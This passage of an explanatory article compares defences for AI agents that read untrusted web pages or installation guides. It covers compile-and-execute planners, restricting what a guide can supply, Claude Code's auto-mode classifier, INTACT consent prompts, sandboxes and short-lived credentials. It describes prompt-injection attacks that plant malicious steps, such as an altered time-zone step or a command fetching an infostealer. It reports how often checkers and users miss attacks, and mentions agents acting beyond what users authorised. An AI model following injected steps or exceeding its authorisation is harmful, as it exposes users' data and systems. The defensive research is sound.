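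2. A model turns the user's request into a Python program that uses only those operations. It works in a sandbox with no access to live websites, web search or passwords.
3. The model tests the program against simulated responses.
4. A separate process runs the program on the live site. Page content can supply values and select branches already in the program.
5. If the program fails, the model receives an error message that contains no page content. It can revise the program up to three times.

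Chow and colleagues compared Baya with agents that choose each action after reading the latest page. The table averages results across three models. The completion rates come from 581 ordinary tasks on four test websites, and the attack rates come from separate tests on two of those sites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs an attack influenced | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
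| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Reactive agent with a browser and the sites' programming interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Reactive agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

Baya completed more tasks than the reactive agents, so its main drawbacks were time, expense and the work of describing each site. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, it led the better reactive agent by only 2.4 percentage points overall and did worse on both shopping sites. The attack column also overstates how dangerous the reactive agents were, because it counts any influence on an agent's behaviour. Attackers reached their final goal in only one of the 12 combinations of reactive agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%.

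### When the plan has to come from a web page

None of these results covers an agent that follows a guide. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, the benchmark used in Baya's completion tests. They judged that an ordinary program could do 81% of the tasks and that the rest needed a program plus a quarantined model to interpret text. None of the tasks required the agent to take its instructions from a page. These judgements assumed that every site had a complete programming interface, but the actual interface of the benchmark's forum supported only a third of the forum's tasks.

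Piet and colleagues put requests such as "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" in a separate category that their design can't handle safely. Foerster and colleagues likewise describe tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data as a fundamental limitation. "Fix this error" is such a task if the model doesn't know the fix. The planner then has to read a guide to do the job, but the guarantee doesn't cover the steps it copies from that guide.

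The harness can preserve part of the guarantee by locking the plan once the agent has made it from a guide, so that pages the agent reads later can't add to it. That first guide still has to be safe. The table compares four ways to restrict what the agent takes from the first guide, using the altered time-zone step in the photo-gallery guide as an example.

| What the agent may take from the guide | What happens to the time-zone step | Cost |
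|---|---|---|
| Only typed values, such as a version number | The plan has no place for it | The agent can't use a fix it didn't already expect |
| A choice among pre-approved actions | It fails unless changing the time zone is on the list | Fixes that need other actions fail too |
| Any step that a separate checker accepts | The checker has to judge whether it fits the request | The checker makes mistakes |
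| Any step in a plan that the user approves | It fails if the user notices it | The user has to read the plan |

**Typed values.** The model plans the repair from its own knowledge, such as updating the library and rebuilding, and takes only the version number from the guide. A field that accepts only version numbers can't hold a command. But as Piet and colleagues point out, checking a value's form doesn't show that it is correct. The guide could still supply an old version with a known security hole, so the harness would also need something like Bagmar and Saraf's pre-installation check. Typed values suit a familiar repair with one missing detail, but are little use for an error that is new to the model.

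**Pre-approved actions.** If an agent can take only actions on a pre-approved list, a poisoned guide can influence which ones it takes and in what order, but can't make it do anything the list doesn't permit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that recommends this general approach, which gives up an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks for security. A customer-service agent may need only a dozen actions, but a coding agent usually needs to run commands, and a list that includes "run any command" provides no protection.

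Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that decides whether to allow an agent's commands based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. It isn't given web pages or the agent's explanations, so a persuasive guide can't influence it directly. It treats anything the agent chose to do itself as unauthorised unless the user's request covers it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised.

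An outside evaluation gives some idea of how much a checker helps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checker to prevent.

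A checker of this kind is best at stopping actions that would be wrong whatever the guide recommended, such as sending passwords to a stranger. It has less evidence for judging a plausible step, such as changing a time zone, which might be part of a legitimate repair, because it isn't given the guide and can't compare it with others. Claude Code also lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the developer can review those changes.

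Piet and colleagues suggest that when a fixed program fails, the agent should stop, replan using only trusted information, or ask the user before it starts reacting to web content. While reacting to web content, it would have fewer permissions; for example, it might be able to read but not change anything. An agent following a guide could similarly read freely, then ask for approval before carrying out the plan.

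### Asking before acting on someone else's content

An ordinary web page often mixes the site's own content with adverts, payment forms and other material from outside companies. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that hides untrusted regions from the agent's planner behind labelled placeholders. The method works when the agent needs only the page's structure, but on a forum it could hide the answer the agent needs.

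INTACT leaves outside content usable and asks for the user's consent before the agent acts on it. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, describes how it works:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which company's code created or changed each element, such as a link, button or text box.
2. After choosing a relevant part of the page, it shows the model one element at a time. The model decides whether the task needs that element, without seeing the text of any other.
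3. The harness permits only actions that the element supports. A paragraph can't be clicked like a button, whatever its text.
4. If an element came from a third party, the harness asks the user before acting on it.

Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted into each. To simulate a compromised agent, Iqbal told the model to follow injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks produced a harmful step in the plan, and each of those steps could at most become a request for consent.

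Isolation stopped most attacks in which the attacker's text told the agent to use a different element, and only 8 of 545 got through the planner. When the attacker wanted the agent to use the attacker's own element, 132 of 546 attacks got through, often with a "Continue" button that looked like the next step in a form. The user then has to make the right decision, and Iqbal didn't test whether users would.

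The requests should at least be infrequent, since INTACT would have asked for consent in only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. In about half of those, it would have asked how to answer a cookie or privacy dialog. The median planning time rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds, though Iqbal estimates that running model calls in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds. Iqbal used the same model to write and judge the plans. In those judgments, INTACT lost necessary functionality in 3.7% of tasks, but nobody ran the plans to check whether they worked.

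INTACT relies on the site's owner being honest, so it wouldn't help if the attacker owned the page, as with the copied Claude Code installation guide. It also controls clicks and typing in a browser, not commands in a terminal. It is therefore better suited to an agent that fills in forms on a legitimate site than to one that follows an installation guide.

### Limiting the damage

Suppose that the agent accepts a bad step and every check lets it through. The remaining controls limit what the attacker gains.

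| Control | Damage it prevents | Damage that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around files | Theft of browser passwords, login cookies and wallet keys stored outside the sandbox | Changes to the project inside it |
| Network restrictions | Downloads from unapproved servers, and sending stolen data to them | Deleted or altered files |
| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Use of a stolen key after it expires, or for anything it doesn't cover | Misuse before it expires |
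| Spending limit | Losses above the limit | Losses below it |
| Approval prompt | Actions that the user recognises as harmful | Actions that the user approves |

The fake Gemini CLI guide shows why combining these controls helps. Its command fetched an infostealer from the attackers' server, so a harness that allowed connections only to official package registries would have blocked the download. If the malware had come from an approved registry, a sandbox could have kept it away from the browser's saved passwords.

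Narrow credentials would matter more in a case like the one Mandiant investigated, where a thief used stolen GitHub tokens to spread a program through about 100 repositories. If each token had covered one repository and expired after an hour, a stolen token would have given the thief access to only that repository for at most an hour.

These controls work even when the model is completely fooled, because they reduce the value of a successful attack. In the middle case of the break-even table, the attacker earned $10 per success and needed 2% of agents to comply. If restrictions cut that to $1 per success, the attacker would need 20%.

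The restrictions also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox protects only the computer it runs on. If the developer publishes the repaired photo gallery, any malicious package in the project goes with it.

### People who approve without reading

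Approval prompts are the easiest of these controls to add, but people often approve without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one normal request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

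Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic sells the product and was making the case for auto mode. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But the commands were meant to look dangerous, and people would probably find it harder to spot an altered installation command, because genuine guides also tell users to download and run scripts.

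Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, according to Anthropic.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often be objecting to the approach rather than to a danger, but they are at least more willing to disagree. An agent following a guide may therefore do better to show the user one list of every command, package and server it took from the page than to send 50 separate prompts.
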